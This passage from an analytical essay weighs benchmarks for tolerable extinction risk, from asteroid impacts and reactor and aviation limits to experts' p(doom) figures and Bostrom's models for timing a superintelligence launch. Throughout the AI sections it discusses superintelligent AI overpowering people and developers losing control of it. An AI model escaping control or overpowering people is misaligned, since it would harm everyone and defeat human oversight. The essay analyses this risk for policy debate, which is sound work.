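Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this survivorship bias could affect the bounds. In their simplest model, humans become capable of science through a chance event that is equally likely in any year. Even if that event normally took billions of years, the bound of 1 in 14,000 would loosen only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

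The bias is limited because, in a very dangerous world, only people who developed science early would develop it at all. Suppose extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science typically took a million years. The few groups that survived to develop science would do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they would look back on a short history. Our long history is therefore still evidence that we don't live in such a world.

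The argument fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because then no group could have developed it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is weak support, since a group can make art long before it can date fossils. Their checks against other records are more convincing. For example, there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years, and our ability to do science hardly depends on how often they happened.

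### Old hazards and a new civilization

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that a hazard can stay the same while the people exposed to it change. Solar storms as large as the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 come once every 100 to 500 years. They did almost no harm for most of human history, but one today could damage power grids and satellites. A germ that once killed an isolated band of people and left no trace could now spread by plane. Baum also counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space prompted some kind of military reaction, and worries that a nuclear power might mistake the next such object for an attack.

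Civilization is also only about 10,000 years old, so 190,000 of humanity's 200,000 years provide no evidence about whether it would collapse. Baum accepts that our long survival makes unsurvivable natural hazards unlikely. The only known one is a nearby stellar explosion, which has a probability of about 3 in a billion per year. For everything else, Baum thinks the risk may be much larger than the survival record suggests, but doesn't estimate it.

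The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their bounds only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. They calculate that a natural disease could have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous, in which case people would have caused most of the risk. Baum's objection is much stronger for the collapse of civilization, which the bounds don't cover.

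If the harm from a solar storm counts as natural, then building more fragile power grids raises the natural level of risk. Anyone who uses that level to decide how much added risk is acceptable would then have to let a laboratory add more.

### Which natural risk?

| Benchmark | Yearly probability | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, from the survival of *Homo sapiens* | Below 1 in 14,000 | Upper bound |
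| Natural extinction, from the survival of *Homo* | Below 1 in 870,000 | Upper bound |
| An event that hasn't happened in 200,000 years (a formula Baum uses) | About 2 in a million | Estimate from zero events |
| Natural extinction or a comparable catastrophe (Ord) | About 1 in a million | Personal judgment |
| Extinction by a 10-kilometre asteroid (Kent) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Estimate |
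| Natural destruction of all life on Earth | Below about 1 in a billion | Upper bound |

The bound from the genus *Homo* is about a thousand times the limit in the asteroid test, and the bound from *Homo sapiens* is another 60 times higher. An experiment with a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction each year would have 800 expected deaths a year. Its proponent could correctly say, using Ord's figure, that this is a tenth of the natural risk, and an opponent could correctly say that it is 100 times the limit in the asteroid test.

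The benchmarks differ partly because they cover different things. An asteroid is one hazard among several, and many events that would kill every human would leave other life on Earth. But the bounds from human survival are also high because even two million years is too short to rule out lower rates. If the oldest known human fossils were only 20,000 years old, the same method would give a bound of 1 in 1,400. Nature would be no more dangerous, but anyone who treated the bound as an acceptable level of added risk could add ten times as much. A risk below the upper bound can also still exceed the natural risk. If the true natural rate were one in 100 million, the experiment in the example would be ten times as dangerous as nature.

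### The case for the asteroid test

Kent reports that many thoughtful people find some version of the argument of dominant risk reasonable, and there is a decent case for it. Laboratories need some limit, and one based on the rate of asteroid impacts does not depend on what suits a particular experiment. The limit is also low. If Ord is right about the total natural risk of extinction, adding a risk of one in a billion a year would increase it by a thousandth. Working to prevent nuclear war might do more good than reducing such a risk further.

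Most of this argument supports setting a low limit, though, not basing it on natural extinction risk. A limit of one in a billion would be just as low if a committee chose it without reference to natural risk. The limit would also need to cover all such experiments together, because small risks add up.

The point about nuclear war can justify working on the larger risk first, but not adding a new one. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one such war in a thousand led to extinction, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose for illustration, the extinction risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000. Under the loosest version of the argument, a laboratory could have added a 1-in-4,000 chance of killing everyone that year because the existing risk was already so high.

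### Kent's objections

Kent's main objection is that a risk people can't avoid doesn't justify imposing one they can avoid. Everyone now alive will very probably die within 120 years, from natural causes if nothing else. But an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their agreement would get little sympathy if it argued that these deaths were few compared with natural deaths.

A defender of the test could reply that the industry certainly kills people, while a collider that passes the test almost certainly kills nobody. That difference is real and might make the collider acceptable, but this argument relies on the low probability of a disaster, so the comparison with asteroid risk is unnecessary.

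Kent also objects that asteroid impacts can be avoided. He doesn't claim to have refuted the test, and says it deserves a more careful discussion than he gives it. But he thinks nobody can legitimately use it to justify a risk of catastrophe without a consensus supporting the test, and he sees none.

### Planetary defence since 2003

When Kent wrote, deflecting an asteroid was only a proposal. On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one. The collision changed the asteroid's speed by 2.6 millimetres a second, according to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), and shortened each orbit by 33 minutes. With years or decades of warning, a similar mission could plausibly stop an asteroid of that size from hitting the Earth.

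In November 2026 the European spacecraft Hera sent back pictures of the damage to Dimorphos, an asteroid that a NASA spacecraft had hit. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) describes a crater almost as wide as the asteroid, which is now tumbling. The impact deflected Dimorphos more than models had predicted, so scientists need Hera's measurements to find out how reliable it is to deflect asteroids this way.

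However, no deflection system is ready. The Washington Times (2026) reports that NASA has located only about 40% of the roughly 25,000 nearby asteroids more than 140 metres across, though Congress had told it to find 90% by 2020. An asteroid 10 kilometres across would have about 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos if it were equally dense. *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022) calculates that people could in theory break up an asteroid that size with an array of nuclear devices, even with six months' warning, but only if they had prepared in advance.

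Telescopes have probably done more than spacecraft to reduce the estimated risk. NASA counts 874 known near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across and thinks about 50 remain to be found. As of 2022, according to Baum, no known object was on course to hit the Earth. Asteroids of at least that size hit about once every 500,000 years on average. If astronomers have ruled out 95% of them for now, the remaining risk is roughly one in ten million a year. (This leaves out comets, which can arrive with little warning. Astronomers discovered comet NEOWISE in 2020 only four months ahead.)

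This progress makes the asteroid test harder to apply. If the limit follows the current risk, each successful survey lowers the limit, and a collider that passed last year could fail this year even though it is no more dangerous. If the limit stays at the long-run average, physicists would be justifying their experiment by comparing it with a risk that astronomers had already shown to be mostly absent.

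## AI extinction probabilities beside asteroids, reactors and aircraft

People at Brookhaven and CERN considered defending a collider by comparing its risk with the risk from asteroids. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the same comparison against the companies developing AI. He worries that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the full abilities of the human mind, might go on to exceed them and overpower people.

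### Russell's two benchmarks

On 2 December 2025, Russell gave pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A lawyer asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the extinction risk from AGI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell replied that we need to be confident the risk is no worse than the background risk "from asteroids and so on". He thought humanity would accept a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", and that nothing he had heard from company heads or other experts suggested the risk from AI was anywhere near that low.

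One in 100 million is also Kent's figure for the yearly chance that a 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth. As a limit on yearly risk, it is ten times as lenient as Kent's version of the asteroid test. With 8.2 billion people alive, it would allow 82 expected deaths a year.

Russell also derived this limit from nuclear power in an interview with Whitworth (2025) that month, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He reasoned that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Both multiples are consistent with an AI risk of one in 1,000 a year, or about 10% over a century.

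Russell's figure for meltdowns is doubtful, because the NRC's 1982 draft guideline for a large core melt was one in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is 1,000 times as lenient. Russell's limit for extinction, however, is too lenient relative to the meltdown limit, since it is only 10 to 100 times stricter. If a meltdown killed 400 people on average, as the NRC once estimated, extinction would kill about 20 million times as many. Keeping expected deaths equal would then require an extinction limit of about 5 × 10^-15 a year, close to the one Kent derived from nuclear waste.

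The reactor comparison therefore supports only the weaker claim that, for technologies with similar benefits, people should tolerate a much lower chance of extinction than of a meltdown. It doesn't lead to any particular number.

### LeCun's asteroid

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has used asteroids to reassure people about AI. The comparison goes back at least to the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, paraphrases him as saying that the risk is as small as that of being wiped out by an asteroid, and *Munk Debate on AI* quotes him calling it "negligible" in the same debate. Lists of expert estimates usually cite a version from April 2024, in which AI doom is less likely than an asteroid strike, and convert it to a probability below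 0.01%. That limit is much too high, because at one in 100 million a year, asteroids have a 0.0001% chance of wiping us out in a century, which is a hundred times lower.

According to a comment under von Wendt's post, the physicist Max Tegmark, who was on the other side of the debate, put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million. The commenter agreed that nobody would need to worry if AI's risk were that low, but thought AI's risk was certainly above 1%. Russell later chose one in 100 million as his limit. He and LeCun therefore disagree about premise 2 of the acceptability argument, whether AI's risk is smaller than the benchmark, but not necessarily about what level of risk is tolerable.

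By September 2026 LeCun was using a different comparison. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", though he considered any figure a wild guess. This comparison is far less reassuring than the one with an asteroid. If the chance of a nuclear holocaust were one in 1,000 a year, AI doom could be 100 times less likely and its probability would still be 1,000 times Russell's limit.

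LeCun is optimistic for engineering reasons. In an interview with Griffiths (2023) before the debate, he compared making AI safe to making turbojets safe, and said that asking how to do it now is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expected engineers to build AI up gradually from systems much less intelligent than people, test each in isolation, and stop if they couldn't make it safe. He cited nuclear-powered cars as a precedent, since people seriously considered them in the 1950s and then abandoned them as too dangerous. In a tweet quoted in a comment on jai's *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be*, LeCun wrote that the risk from imperfect safety would be worth the benefits, "like driving, flying, or paying online".

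Jets became very safe partly because investigators studied the wreckage of those that crashed, which works only if somebody survives to investigate. LeCun expects small, survivable failures to come first and teach engineers what they need to know. Russell, who also compares AI to an aircraft, described it to Whitworth as an untested one that the whole world boards and that never lands. The two comparisons rest on opposite assumptions about whether AI will fail in small ways before it can fail in a big one, and we can't tell from the safety record of jets which assumption is right.

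### Boeing, Russian roulette and pandemics

The aircraft comparison reached a wider public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Coxon wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI do what people intend, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make them safe.

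At IATA's rate of 0.12 deaths per million flights, a passenger would have to board about 880,000 flights, or 240 a day for ten years, to run a 10% risk of dying in a crash. The comparison depends on how much flying is counted. A 10% risk is about 830,000 times the risk of one flight, but only about 230 times the risk of flying once a day for ten years.

The image is also ambiguous. If Boeing meant a one-in-10 chance that even one plane of the new generation would ever crash, that would be an excellent safety record, since most widely used airliners have had at least one fatal accident. Readers are alarmed because they picture their own flight crashing. That picture does fit extinction, which would kill everyone.

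Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". An unsigned summary, *AI Safety Concerns Highlighted at New Delhi Summit* (2026), says he also repeated the reactor comparison there. One pull of the trigger with one bullet in six chambers carries a 17% risk, which falls within Hinton's range of 10% to 20% for extinction by AI. But Russell's complaint is mainly about consent, because someone who plays Russian roulette normally risks their own life, while the companies are risking everyone's. The complaint would still apply if the risk were one in a thousand.

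The campaign group PauseAI has turned the Russian roulette comparison into a risk ladder. Its *List of p(doom) values* places experts' estimates among risks such as ten pulls of the trigger, a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping and the yearly risk of a shark attack. These risks cover different periods, and PauseAI warns that the estimates do too. Readers can still see at a glance that the estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is close to the risk from one pull of the trigger, while LeCun's is close to the yearly risk of a shark attack.

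The best-known comparison contains no numbers. On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement compares only priorities, the signatories didn't have to agree on how likely extinction was or whether any level of that risk was acceptable, and nobody could accuse them of treating pandemics as a risk that people accept. For the same reason, the statement gives little help to a government deciding how much to spend on each risk or whether to allow a particular AI system.

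### What the AI numbers measure

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The table shows that people who give a p(doom) may be estimating quite different things.

| Who, and when | Estimate | Of what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | The next decade |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Not stated |
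| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, 2024 | 50% | AI "wiping us all out" | "Undefined" |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Mean 14.4%, median 5% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | 100 years |

Mostaque's and Legg's words come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence. Legg added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

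One person's estimate can depend on how the outcome is defined. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of the deadliest outcomes at about 20%. Hinton has said that his own impression is above 50%, but that he settles on 10% to 20% after taking other people's views into account. According to Axios, he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

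People also repeat these figures carelessly. Whitworth credits Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with an estimate of 10%, but the figure seems to have come from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who gave it as his own estimate while interviewing Pichai in June 2025. In his testimony, Russell said he didn't know where the widely quoted estimates came from. He had heard 25% from the economist Daron Acemoglu but could say only that it was Acemoglu's best guess.

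All of these AI extinction probabilities are personal judgments. The aircraft figure comes from counting deaths and flights, and the asteroid figure from craters and telescope surveys, but no comparable record exists for AGI. Physicists can also argue that colliders are safe because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, but superintelligent machines have no natural precedent.

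### Ten percent in ten years

To compare Hubinger's estimate with Russell's limit, we have to convert it into a yearly rate. Take it as exactly 10% and assume that the danger is the same every year. Using the formula for converting between periods:

*h* = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/10) = 1 − 0.9^0.1 ≈ 0.0105

That is 1.05% a year, about a million times Russell's one in 100 million. For each person it is about 10,500 micromorts a year, or 29 a day. A general anaesthetic carries ten micromorts, so on this estimate everyone on Earth faces a daily risk equal to that of nearly three general anaesthetics.

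Multiplying 0.0105 by 8.2 billion people gives about 86 million expected deaths a year, more than the number of people who now die each year from all causes. But this is an average over possibilities, and at that rate any given year has a nearly 99% chance of no deaths from AI-caused extinction.

A constant rate is hard to believe, because most people who worry about AI expect the danger to come from systems that nobody has built yet. The risk may be very low this year and far higher in the year when someone builds one. The yearly figure is useful for comparison with a yearly limit, but it doesn't mean that waiting a year would cause 86 million deaths, or that each year we survive removes a tenth of the danger.

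### Does the gap of a million survive?

The gap depends heavily on whose estimate goes into the formula.

| Estimate | Yearly rate, if constant | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in 10 years (Hubinger's minimum) | 1.05% | 1,050,000 |
| 14.4% in 100 years (researchers' mean) | 0.16% | 160,000 |
| 5% in 100 years (researchers' median) | 0.05% | 51,000 |
| 0.38% by 2100 (median superforecaster, 2022) | 0.005% | 5,000 |
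| 0.01% in 100 years (the ceiling attributed to LeCun, with an assumed period) | 0.0001% | 100 |

The superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, took part in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. PauseAI notes that specialists in the same study put the extinction risk from AI at 3%.

So "a million times" depends on Hubinger's estimate, but even the lowest of these figures is 100 times the limit. Anyone who puts AI below the limit must mean the asteroid comparison literally, as LeCun perhaps did.

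A risk of 1.05% a year would still be too high under a looser benchmark. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' loosest bound on natural extinction, 1 in 14,000 a year, is about 7,000 times Russell's limit, and the 1.05% risk is almost 150 times that bound. The superforecasters' figure is below the bound, however, and someone who wanted to defend AI could choose it as the benchmark for that reason.

If Hinton is right that these estimates are wild guesses, we can't be confident that the true risk is tiny. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that Hubinger's 10% is the right figure, and a 99% chance that there is no risk at all. Your overall estimate is then 0.1% over the decade, which is about 10,000 times Russell's limit. To get below the limit, you would have to think the chance that Hubinger is right is less than about one in a million, and hardly anyone should be that sure about a technology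 that doesn't exist yet.

This argument may prove too much. A stranger with no evidence could announce that a new battery will destroy the world, and it might be hard to explain why the chance that the stranger is right is below one in a million. With a battery, we can at least rely on well-tested physics and experience with many similar batteries. We have much less to rely on for AGI, and some of the people building it are among those giving the warnings. That is a good reason to take their estimates more seriously than the stranger's, but it doesn't show that 10% is accurate.

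Experience could never show that AI meets Russell's limit. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the rate is below one in 100 million a year would take about 300 million years without an extinction. Developers could therefore meet the limit only with an argument about how the systems work, which makes it close to a demand for proof, expressed as a probability. Russell would probably accept that, since his research centre works on AI that is "provably beneficial".

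### Condemning a risk by comparison

Arguing that a large risk is unacceptable merely because people refuse a smaller one is a mistake, just like arguing that a small risk is acceptable merely because they accept a larger one. Hansson calls the first argument the converse sheer size fallacy, and the Boeing comparison comes close to it. Passengers would refuse a plane with one-in-10 odds because they could take another plane or stay at home. Axios adds that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a drug, but people with advanced cancer sometimes do. Nick Bostrom has compared developing AI to risky surgery for this reason.

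Russell's comparisons have the same gap. The risk limit for reactors reflects the cost of making them safe and the other ways to generate electricity. AI has different benefits and alternatives, so the same limit doesn't automatically apply to it. The asteroid benchmark is worse, because the frequency of asteroid impacts has no bearing on the value of AI. People haven't accepted the asteroid risk, either. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of American adults said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

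But a comparison used to argue that AI's risk is unacceptable can be better supported than the plant manager's remark about driving. Reactor limits apply to risks that an industry imposes on neighbours who can't easily avoid them, and AI's risks are much more like those than a chemical plant's risks are like driving's. The size of the gap also gives some idea of the benefits needed to justify the risk. At the NRC's value of about $10 million per cancer death avoided, 86 million expected deaths a year would be valued at $860 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output. No ordinary gain in productivity could justify that, though a technology that cured most diseases might.

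Russell also has an argument that doesn't depend on the comparison. He told Whitworth that he thinks people can build AI that is both superintelligent and safe, by a long and difficult path that companies aren't following. If so, the choice is like the one between pesticides A and B. A company shouldn't impose a 10% risk, or a 0.1% risk, if it could get the same benefits more safely without unreasonable expense or delay. Russell believes no company can slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it and its investors would replace its chief executive, so he wants governments to act.

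### Borrowing a target from other industries

Russell wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Aviation regulators already do this for failures of aircraft systems. A failure that would greatly increase the crew's workload should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that would probably destroy the plane no more than once in a billion flight hours.

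Regulators derived the last number from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion hours. The target therefore applies to one kind of failure in one aircraft, and all the system failures in that aircraft together may cause accidents at 100 times that rate.

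Applying this target to AI would require a unit to replace the flight hour. An hour of operation seems the natural choice, and at 10^-9 per hour, a single AI system running all year would have about a 1-in-114,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe were extinction, that would be nearly 900 times Russell's limit. If a million copies ran all year and each could fail independently, the target would allow an expected total of almost nine extinctions a year. Copies of one model would probably share the same flaws, so adding up their risks would give the wrong total, though nobody knows by how much.

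Counting each release of a new model avoids the problem of copies. Ten releases a year, each with a risk of 10^-9, would add up to Russell's limit. But some of the danger might arise before release, while a company is training or testing a model, or from several companies' models acting together.

The clearest denominator for extinction risk is a calendar year for the whole world, because extinction can happen only once and to everyone. This doesn't settle who is responsible for the risk. Regulators could allot each of five companies a fifth of the allowable risk, but each company could argue that it adds no risk because the other four would build the same thing anyway. If regulators accepted this argument from all five, nobody would be responsible for any of the risk. This is the problem of many small risks again, except that here each company can blame the others.

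British nuclear limits depend on whether they apply to individual or societal risk. British regulators have treated a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A 10% chance of extinction from AI in ten years, or about 1% a year, exceeds the first limit by a factor of about 100 and the second by about 10,000. For accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 people or more, the upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the objective is 1 in 10 million, which is the figure Russell gives for a meltdown. An extinction risk could satisfy all of these limits and still mean hundreds of expected deaths a year, because regulators didn't set them with accidents that kill billions in mind.

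Tegmark has proposed a nuclear precedent in which everyone was at risk. In May 2025 he urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before they build it, as physicists did before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when some feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton later recalled that he would have stopped the project if the odds had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Three in a million for a single test is 300 times Russell's limit for a whole year. Tegmark calls the equivalent probability for AI the Compton constant and estimates it at above 90%. The physicists could calculate how fast a fusion reaction would lose energy, but no accepted theory allows a comparable calculation for a superintelligent machine.

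### Why developers test capabilities instead

Most leading AI companies base their safety rules on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for them.

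Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung defend roughly this practice in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what people ultimately care about, but much harder to apply reliably. A company can test whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a virus. To turn the result into a probability of mass death, it would also have to estimate how many people would try, how many would succeed, and how well governments would respond. So they recommend that companies choose acceptable levels of risk, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should eventually set the acceptable levels of risk.

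A company can set capability thresholds without first stating how much risk it considers tolerable. Every such threshold implies some judgment about this, but if the company never states it, outsiders can't compare it with the standards for reactors or aircraft. The company has an obvious reason to leave it unstated. If its own staff put the chance of extinction at over 10%, it could hardly announce a limit of one in 100 million and carry on as before.

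Even if a company published its estimate of extinction risk, it could choose favourable assumptions to meet a target. Aviation's calculations can fail this way too. Boeing did not classify a malfunction of one flight-control system on the 737 MAX as catastrophic, so it didn't hold the system to the 10^-9 standard. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators enforcing a numerical target for AI would need to be able to check the reasoning behind a company's estimate, but for now they would mostly be comparing one group's judgment with another's.

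### What risk would the public tolerate?

Russell's testimony was about what "the human race would accept as reasonable". A survey might be able to measure that, but most polls about AI ask about policies rather than probabilities. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as fast as possible.

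These answers suggest that most Americans would reject a 10% chance of extinction, but not whether they would set the limit at one in a million or one in a billion. "Proven safe" might mean no risk at all to one person and about the risk of flying to another. At the Munk Debate, 67% of the audience agreed beforehand that AI poses an existential threat, and 64% agreed afterwards. Someone could agree and still think the benefits justify the risk.

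Asking people directly for a maximum probability has problems too. Most people in Murakami and colleagues' survey couldn't identify the correct size of a small risk from five options. People who can't tell one in a million from one in a billion may give an answer that mostly reflects the options on the form. A better survey would describe the benefits, say who receives them, and offer a choice between faster development and slower, safer development at several levels of risk. This would show what trade people are willing to make, which is closer to what a government needs to know than whether they would accept an added risk comparable to that from asteroids.

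## Present death rates as a reason to accept AI risk

Russell's comparisons include the people AI might kill but not those it might save. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers both in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine could find ways to prevent many of those deaths. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play that game is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky bypass operation.

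The 170,000 deaths do not by themselves justify a new risk, just as natural deaths did not excuse Kent's imaginary industry. Bostrom's argument is stronger because superintelligence might prevent the deaths he cites, whereas the Evanston plant does nothing to make driving safer. He also says what happens if we refuse the risk, and he measures the risk and the benefit in the same unit, years of life.

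### A cutoff of 97%

In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when:

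(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the cutoff would fall to 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

These cutoffs are break-even points for an average. A launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone immediately would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but no one would be likely to live 56 years.

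Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected fraction of people killed. Under the model, it would therefore be acceptable to kill 96 of every 100 people so that the other four could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. A defender could reply that sharing a risk equally is fairer than sacrificing some people for others. That is a good reply, but it means life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters.

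### Waiting for a better surgeon

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's next model allows this. Let *p* be the risk of extinction if the launch happens today, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40, or 2.5%), and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The delay that maximises life expectancy is:

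*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, the model recommends launching at once. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
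| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

(The reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction takes a risk of 50% to 45%.)

If the risk is 50% now and falls by 10% a year, launching now would give a life expectancy of 700 years, which easily passes the first test. But waiting 9.4 years would give about 910, because the risk would have fallen to 19%. After that, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, and ordinary deaths during the year would cancel the gain. As with the two pesticides, launching now would be better than nothing but worse than the alternative, which here is waiting. The 97% cutoff therefore applies only if the choice is now or never.

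The optimal delays depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If people also care 3% less about each successive year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly, perhaps for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. This works only if developers can study a dangerous system without losing control of it, and if their rivals give them time. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is currently a few months ahead.

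He also says the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". Nobody controls the timing, and a badly designed pause could become permanent or push development into secret or military projects.

### The young and the old

The model probably exaggerates the cost of waiting. It turns 40 years of remaining life into a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would be right if people died at the same rate at every age. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or only 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Putting 0.76% into the formula in the example above extends the wait from 9.4 years to 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. (The best answer is somewhere in between, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older.)

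A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country loses even less by waiting, because that person already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to deliver and has less than a 1% chance of dying during a ten-year delay. But at the same rate of safety progress, an 80-year-old with eight years left should, under the formula, favour an immediate launch at any risk below 54%.

Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favors launching sooner. He also thinks that old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their parents roughly cancel out. But an 80-year-old who gets the early launch they want risks eight years of their own life and about sixty years of a 20-year-old's.

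### Is the long life likely?

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that it would, and that otherwise a safe launch leaves life expectancy at 40 years. The average after a safe launch is then 176 years, and the cutoff is 77%. With a 1% chance, the cutoff is still 25%.

The argument holds even if the treatment is very unlikely to work, which should make us suspicious of it. With the last set of numbers, the model implies that a one-in-four chance of killing everyone is worth taking for a treatment that has only a 1% chance of working. This is because the benefit is so large that even a small chance of it dominates the calculation.

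People may also value their first 40 years far more than the next 1,360. Bostrom agrees that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. His later models make only a mild adjustment for this, which would lower the 97% cutoff to roughly 93%. For someone who thinks 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40, the cutoff would be 50%.

The same medicine might also arrive by a slower route, through ordinary research or much less capable AI systems. Bostrom finds that this possibility could justify a much longer wait. Suppose such medicine could soon raise life expectancy to 200 years. In the example with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best delay would then be about 24 years, and the risk at launch would be 4%. He doubts that medicine from near-AGI systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and time to spread.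 Treatments designed by a superintelligence might face some of the same delays.

### Economists' estimates of a tolerable risk

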